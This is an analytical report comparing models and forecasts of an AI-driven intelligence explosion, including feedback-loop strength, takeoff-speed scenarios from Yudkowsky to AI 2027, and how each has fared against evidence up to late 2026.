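Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that produced one, and it would change if the draws came from different ranges than those chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency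 progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Small changes in method move the central estimate across the threshold. Using only the science-exam price raises efficiency returns to about 1.4, while counting experiment compute as well as staff in research effort lowers them to 0.8. The average also mixes different quantities, because one estimate, only 0.09 a year, is for gains that don't depend on scale, while others include gains from scale.

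### After full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts after AI has taken over all AI research. The scenario is a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

Davidson and Houlden's model needs an initial speed-up, a value of r and a distance to the limits of software. Five researchers' guesses about the speed-up implied that software would progress 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the survey asked the question. A simple formula gives about 15, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 for the extra researchers by 5.5 for their faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would probably have already found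 the easiest improvements.

To estimate r, they start from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it first up to 4 and then down to 1.7, for much the same reasons as in Davidson's earlier report with Eth. They then lower it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. If only the increase for post-training were left out, the same steps would give about 0.8, which is below the threshold. Their range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes that value.

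The limits to software improvement are the most speculative part. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations by one estimate, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, give or take a factor of 100. They add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for ways to learn better than a brain, which, for instance, gets little data for its size and spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research. Together, these factors mean software could improve by between a million and 10¹⁶ times before reaching its limits. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software improves towards them.

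Their results are in years of AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 rate. Software supplied half of that progress, so achieving three years' worth through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. The last column shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

| Progress compressed | Full model | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years into one year | 57% | 60% |
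| 10 years into one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years into four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years into four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities. It speeds progress up in some simulations, but in others r is below 1 or software reaches its limits, and these effects roughly cancel out. The headline result, that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, therefore mostly reflects a one-time speed-up. The feedback matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for all of the chance of ten years' progress. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency at first takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

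Davidson and Houlden describe their forecasts as more conservative than Bostrom's. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require extreme gains in efficiency or a new kind of AI. Their central assumptions do not produce a takeoff lasting only minutes or days.

### What the models leave out

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | People with AI tools | People and AI, with some tasks always left to people | AI alone |
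| Experiment compute | Part of research effort | Left out | Fixed, but labour can partly replace it |
| Result | Loop at 0.56 of the required strength | Explosion in 49% of draws | Acceleration in about 60% of simulations |

These results describe different situations, so they don't contradict one another, and averaging them would be a mistake. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself while people do much of the research, but strong enough once they do none.

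The larger difference is over experiment compute. Tadepalli says a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. Davidson and Houlden include experiment compute but assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. At a lower elasticity, the later part of their acceleration would disappear unless experiments got cheaper as software improved. The initial speed-up would also shrink, but not necessarily disappear.

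### Naam's case against a runaway

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also says that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

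Naam's gap of five to ten times is much larger than the paper's own figures imply, since a loop at 0.56 needs to be only 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. The lower rows of the earlier table do reach his range. With labour at a third of research effort, the loop falls short by a factor of about five, or eight if the uplift is also 2.5-fold. His estimate is therefore defensible for spring 2026, but it assumes the pessimistic answer to nearly every open question. Because it describes people working with AI, it can't support his further suggestion that fully autonomous AI research might not run away either.

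METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled provides a test. A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress while people and chips keep growing, because every improvement brings a smaller one after it. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, once growth has settled,

overall pace = pace without feedback / (1 − strength)

A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles the pace of progress, and 0.56 multiplies it by 2.3. Naam suggests a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed progress up by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR credited AI with about 80 per cent of the doubling, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.44. If METR is right, Naam's estimate is too low. Naam could still be correct if the doubling came mainly from better reinforcement learning, or if METR's lowest figure of 1.1 is accurate. Growth at Anthropic has hardly had time to settle, so 0.44 could be too high or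 too low.

### Linch's case for more acceleration

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same doubling in the pace of progress. Linch adopts Cotra's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, because doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in research. Linch points out that physicists who thought twice as fast wouldn't have halved the time the Manhattan Project took to build a bomb.

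The reasoning is sound, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives a similar number. In that model, half of progress comes from compute, so doubling the overall pace requires either researchers who think nine times as fast or about 39 times as many researchers.

Linch says that a twofold speed-up this year could become fourfold and then eightfold. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold speed-up would require researchers to think 49 times as fast, and an eightfold one 225 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The argument that makes today's uplift look impressive also implies that each further doubling of the pace requires a much larger increase in thinking speed. Linch replies, in effect, that there is no known obstacle, and Mowshowitz notes that METR has seen no strongly diminishing returns so far. These are fair reasons not to expect the acceleration to stop soon,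 but they don't show that it will compound.

Anthropic's staff polls allow a rough check. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a 12-fold uplift in October, while the Mythos models gained about 16 points on Anthropic's index. The uplift therefore grew by about 7 per cent per point, no better than the earlier 9 per cent and less than half of what a self-sustaining loop would need. This is weak evidence, because the polls were informal and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal an ECI point. Still, the uplift seems to have risen because the models improved so much, and there is no sign that each point adds more than before.

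Linch's numbers could still come true without a self-sustaining loop. By the formula above, a strength of 0.75 would eventually quadruple the pace and 0.875 would multiply it by eight, although growth takes longer to settle as the strength approaches 1. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, now suggests in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. Progress at four or eight times the old pace would leave institutions very little time whether or not the loop sustained itself.

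The threshold would matter most when the supply of chips and people grew more slowly. If their growth halved, progress would eventually slow to half its former pace with a feedback loop at 0.75, but would keep accelerating with a loop above 1.

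## How have the takeoff scenarios fared against the evidence?

People described how a takeoff would go long before anyone could measure AI's effect on AI research. Part of the period they described has now passed, so we can compare their scenarios with what happened. Each scenario makes assumptions about how hard AI is to improve and how much effort will go into improving it, and a failed prediction can show which assumption was wrong.

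### One project or many

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big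 community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a single team will find it very hard to improve its AI alone, and leaks of information will keep competitors close together.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, whereas a sufficiently good AI could do the engineering.

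The years before human-level AI have looked more like Hanson's picture. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Frontier AI has also needed enormous capital, which makes it hard for a small project to compete. On the other hand, METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly through AI, a speedup that Engelbart's tools never gave his team.

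A short lead could still become a long one. If research ran ten times as fast, a company two months ahead would have a lead equal to 20 months of research at the old pace. The main disagreement in 2008 was about whether rivals could still copy the leader quickly enough, and no company's research has yet sped up enough to settle it.

### Takeoffs of days and takeoffs of years

Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes to days starts from a machine that matches people in general ability, so nothing that has happened so far could refute it. However, the cheap hardware and unused text that would have made it likely are gone. The remaining possibility is a sudden algorithmic gain on chips that companies already own.

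The best-known argument for a smoother path came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough in a small group with an acceleration spread across many contributors, and expected the latter. As a test, he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent.

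Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. He argued that before anyone has an AI that transforms the economy, someone will have one that is nearly as good, and it will already have large effects. The same applies to self-improvement, because mediocre AI researchers should come before excellent ones. In Bostrom's terms, this means that recalcitrance never drops suddenly, and effort rises as each generation of AI proves useful. Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with Bostrom's. He expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, and his view implies that AI would change the world sooner than Bostrom's view does.

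People who expected a sudden leap pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to science and industry. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for those abilities, so they could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful work at every step.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to history. World output doubled in the three centuries after 1300 without having doubled in the previous 1,200 years. Even this was not a clear exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. The test cannot yet be applied to AI, because world output grows by only a few per cent a year. Christiano's reasoning about mediocre researchers has held up better than the alternative so far, because agents that fix bugs, tune settings and run small experiments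 have arrived well before any that could run a laboratory.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020). The researchers examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. They found ten events that clearly added more than a century's progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. They also listed 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps.

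The researchers found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but they had chosen many of the trends because someone suspected a jump in them. Most of the trends also ran for decades or centuries, so the chance of a large jump in any particular few years is much lower than ten in 37. Tom Davidson tentatively gave AI a 6 per cent chance of a substantial jump around the human level, using AI Impacts' definition of more than ten years of progress in one step.

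Nothing in the recent record of AI comes close to meeting that definition. Claude Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, which is a thirtieth of the ten-year threshold. This makes an overnight leap less likely, but it isn't evidence against a takeoff lasting a year, because smooth progress can still be very fast.

### Davidson's underestimate

Davidson developed that possibility in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it could readily do all of them. His best guess was that the second level would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected software and hardware to get harder to improve, but he also expected spending to rise and AI to take over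 more of the research. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the transition would take less than a year, a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than three years and an 80 per cent chance that it would take less than ten.

Davidson thought AI that could do all cognitive tasks was unlikely by 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives his model's central date as 2040, while Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives it as 2043. Both sources consider those dates too late.

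Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to underestimated growth in effective compute. Davidson's model, like an earlier one by Ajeya Cotra, assumed growth of about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's data imply 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but both models assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30 per cent a year, when the measured gain was threefold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and had assumed that progress would be slower on harder tasks. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

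Davidson therefore overestimated recalcitrance, at least from 2020 to 2025. The correction strengthens the case for a fast takeoff, but less than it seems to. The threefold figure is uncertain, and if many efficiency gains depended on larger training runs, spending accounts for some of the improvement. The revised date of 2030 is also still a forecast.

Davidson gave separate odds for a takeoff that starts when AI can do 20 per cent of AI research and ends when it can do all of it: 10 per cent that it takes under a year, 30 per cent under three years and 70 per cent under ten. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. If leading work under supervision counts as automating it, that takeoff has begun, and Davidson's odds imply a 30 per cent chance that it ends by August 2029. He guessed that research would go about 1.3 times as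 fast at the start, which matches the lower estimates for software research in spring 2026.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more aggressive forecast in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* projects that larger training runs and better algorithms will raise effective compute roughly 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, with additional gains from turning chatbots into agents. On this basis, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

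His inputs have held up. Effective compute grows 13,000-fold in four years at 10.7-fold a year, and more than 450,000-fold at the 26-fold rate implied by Ho and colleagues' capability scale. His estimate falls between the two. He also expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and by July Wall Street was forecasting about $730 billion in AI capital spending for the year.

Aschenbrenner's more dramatic claim was that a company could run the equivalent of a hundred million automated researchers and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That would require efficiency to improve by another factor of about 100,000 without further gains becoming much harder to achieve. He considered the shortage of compute for experiments and expected clever researchers to get round most of it. His success in predicting the growth of spending and compute is no evidence for this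 claim, because companies achieved that growth by buying chips, while the faster algorithmic progress would have to come mainly from ideas. Agents that complete fewer than half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks are also a long way from the automated researchers he described.

### *AI 2027* and its multipliers

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. The writers chose 2027 because it was their most likely year for the key events, but their median dates were later. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*.

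OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast later and three times as fast in January 2027. A "superhuman coder", which can do the work of the best human programmers faster and at low cost, arrives in March 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people alone would need for each later stage, with no increase in training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work.

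| AI at the start of the stage | Next milestone | Median time for people alone | Speed-up at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, or none (15 per cent chance) | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | General superintelligence | 95 years | 250-fold |

The three stages add up to well over a century of human research, which AI completes in about a year. Recalcitrance rises steeply, with each stage about five times as hard as the last, but the takeoff is fast because research speed rises even more steeply, reaching 2,000-fold at the end. The numbers are based largely on judgement, and the 80 per cent interval for the last stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

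Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* shows what such speeds would require. A 2,500-fold speed-up might come from choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute for each. Each of these improvements would be a remarkable achievement, and the scenario would require something like all of them at once.

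### Comparing like with like

The multiplier in *AI 2027* measures how fast a company improves its algorithms compared with the same company without AI. It accounts for the time that experiments take but excludes progress from larger training runs. It therefore shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer or its staff's 12-fold estimate of their own speed. The estimates of software research speed based on Anthropic's code and its March poll are more comparable, and they ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 for spring and early summer 2026.

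METR's result needs a conversion, because it covers all progress. If AI made Anthropic's overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and algorithms had supplied half of it, as *AI 2027* assumes, then algorithmic progress must have sped up by

(1.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2.6

If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, the answer is 2.2. The table sets this and other results beside the scenario.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
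|---|---|---|
| Score on a coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Compute used to train the leading public model, late 2025 | 10²⁷ operations | About 5 × 10²⁶ (largest known run) |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | Almost $40 billion a year (Anthropic) |
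| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI, November) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress, end of 2026 | 1.9-fold | 2.2- to 2.6-fold, if METR is right about Anthropic |

This is a good record for a scenario from April 2025. Its weakest predictions were about politics. *AI 2027* described China merging its AI projects in the section "China Wakes Up", but AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, conceded in August 2026 that this had apparently not happened. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was about seven months, close to the predicted six.

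The group's overall grade for 2025 was 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which it raised to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. The grade depends on how the measures are combined, and averaging individual predictions rather than categories gives 75 per cent for 2025, because nearly half of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Research speed had been one of the worst results, because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset. METR's assessment, published after the August grade, would improve it, but METR's lowest estimate of the acceleration, 1.1, would put algorithmic progress far behind the scenario.

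*AI 2027* has done well on the years it forecast mostly by extending trends. It says its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, when AI's contribution to research begins to drive events in the scenario.

### Five years later, then sooner again

The forecasters have since found a serious flaw in their original timeline model. It assumed, without their noticing, that software never gets harder to improve. Under that assumption, an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. This amounts to setting β to zero in the Jones model, the opposite of Davidson's mistake.

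The revised model of December 2025 corrected this and added experiment compute. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone, partly because the earlier model had left out diminishing returns and partly because it contained a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experiments, and other changes in the settings added about a year each.

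The new model forecasts a takeoff that is less explosive as well as later. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, an r of roughly 2. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last if the AI improves only in research judgement, an r of about 0.8. Doublings still got faster in 38 per cent of simulations. Growing compute could also lead to superintelligence without a self-sustaining loop.

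Expected dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a slightly weaker milestone, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. It also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

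The August method extrapolates coding uplift, U, by assuming that U − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level for an automated coder at 20. The wait is therefore

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or until about spring 2028. With a doubling time of ten months it would be early 2030. The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff polls, whose weaknesses are well known. Taken literally, the rise from fourfold in March to 12-fold in October implies a doubling time of 3.7 months, and uplift would reach 20 in about January 2027. If programmers are still indispensable at Anthropic in the spring, that will be a reason to distrust the polls.

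The group is somewhat reassured that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they admit that they may have favoured their existing views. Their forecasts now apply only if development goes as fast as technology allows, so a regulatory delay would not count against them.

### The slower views

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took nearly forty years to exploit fully because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from product development and the slow spread of products through organisations. Methods may improve quickly, but reliable real-world use depends on feedback, regulation and institutional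 change, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

On this view, the recalcitrance that matters is in the world outside the laboratory, and extra AI researchers do little to reduce it. Much of the evidence fits. AI systems have repeatedly done worse at real work than their benchmark results suggested, and Google DeepMind reported no speed-up even after AI had taken over most of its coding.

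AI companies are the hardest case for the theory. In less than two years Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing nearly all of it, which changed how a whole organisation works. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that software firms are the easiest place for AI to spread, because their staff build the tools and face few safety rules. This defends their forecast for hospitals and factories, but a software intelligence explosion could begin without AI spreading to either.

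*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out where the two camps agree. Both expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can, and accepted that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also expected most existing benchmarks to soon stop distinguishing the best models. Rapid progress on benchmarks and the slow spread of AI through the economy are therefore consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and *AI 2027*.

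Ege Erdil, who led the chess estimate of r, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that software alone would not produce an explosion, because research needs compute, and that AI still lacked many of the abilities that ordinary jobs require. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

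Erdil's median of 2040 is 14 years away, which is shorter than the "multi-decade" wait in the earlier essay. It is compatible with everything that has happened at Anthropic, because a company can double its pace once and then run short of chips or easy ideas. If the growth of compute slows around 2030, before AI can take over research, Erdil's date will look better than any in *AI 2027*. A sceptic who gives an explosion a one-in-five chance within about two years still takes the possibility seriously.

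### What forecasters expected, and one who changed his mind

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

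The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Assuming that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median estimates were 20.5 and 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. The groups still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect society. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, less than a 0.5 per cent chance, while the experts gave each more than 18 per cent.

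METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and the experts were not representative of the field. The question sets a stricter test than the doubled pace METR later found at Anthropic, but it starts from an earlier and slower period. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows about 1.5 million-fold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to increase more than 1,200-fold a year. A generous conversion makes Anthropic's doubled pace equivalent to 680-fold growth a year, which is most of the way there on a logarithmic scale, but estimates of ordinary software progress make that conversion hard to believe. The last two-year period that could qualify begins in January 2027.

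Individual forecasts have since moved towards faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he gives the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

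That progress is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model on thousands of chips. Patel's forecast therefore depends on AI's mathematical ability carrying over to choosing experiments, and on those experiments remaining affordable. He may well be right about the first, since models already plan small experiments more efficiently than experts do.

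### Which claims have met a test

The claims that have failed so far are mostly about the period before human-level AI: how cheap hardware would be, how fast algorithms would improve, and how far one company would lead. The decisive claims are about what happens once AI can do most or all of the research. The first dated test of these claims is in March 2027, when *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman coder, and Aschenbrenner's forecast can be checked at the end of that year.

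| Scenario | Recalcitrance | Optimisation power | Tests so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Low for a system that can improve itself | Comes from the system, even in a small project | Failed on small projects: the frontier needed huge capital | A leap by one project once its AI does the research |
| Hanson, 2008 | High for any one team, since progress needs many small insights | Spread across many contributors | Passed: leads are short | Whether leads stay short as research speeds up |
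| Bostrom, 2014 | Low near human level | Rises with investment, then with AI's own work | Passed on investment, failed on unread content | A takeoff of minutes to days |
| Christiano, 2018 | No sudden fall | Grows with AI's usefulness | Passed: weak AI researchers came first | A four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling |
| Davidson, 2023 | Rises moderately | Spending and automation both accelerate | Failed: algorithms improved much faster than the model assumed | The time from 20 per cent to full automation |
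| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Low enough for 100,000-fold more efficiency | Huge numbers of automated researchers | Passed on investment and compute | AI researchers by 2027, then a decade's progress in a year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Rises steeply | Rises more steeply still | Mixed: somewhat behind schedule overall, wrong about China and the size of the lead | Superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by December |
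| AI Futures Project's revisions, 2025–26 | Higher than in *AI 2027* | Slower growth in chips and staff | Too recent to test | Automated coder around 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | High in the wider economy | Limited by how fast institutions change | Mixed: AI is unreliable at real work but spread quickly inside AI companies | Decades of gradual change |
| Erdil, 2025–26 | High without more compute | Depends on growth in chips | No decisive test yet | Full automation around 2040 |
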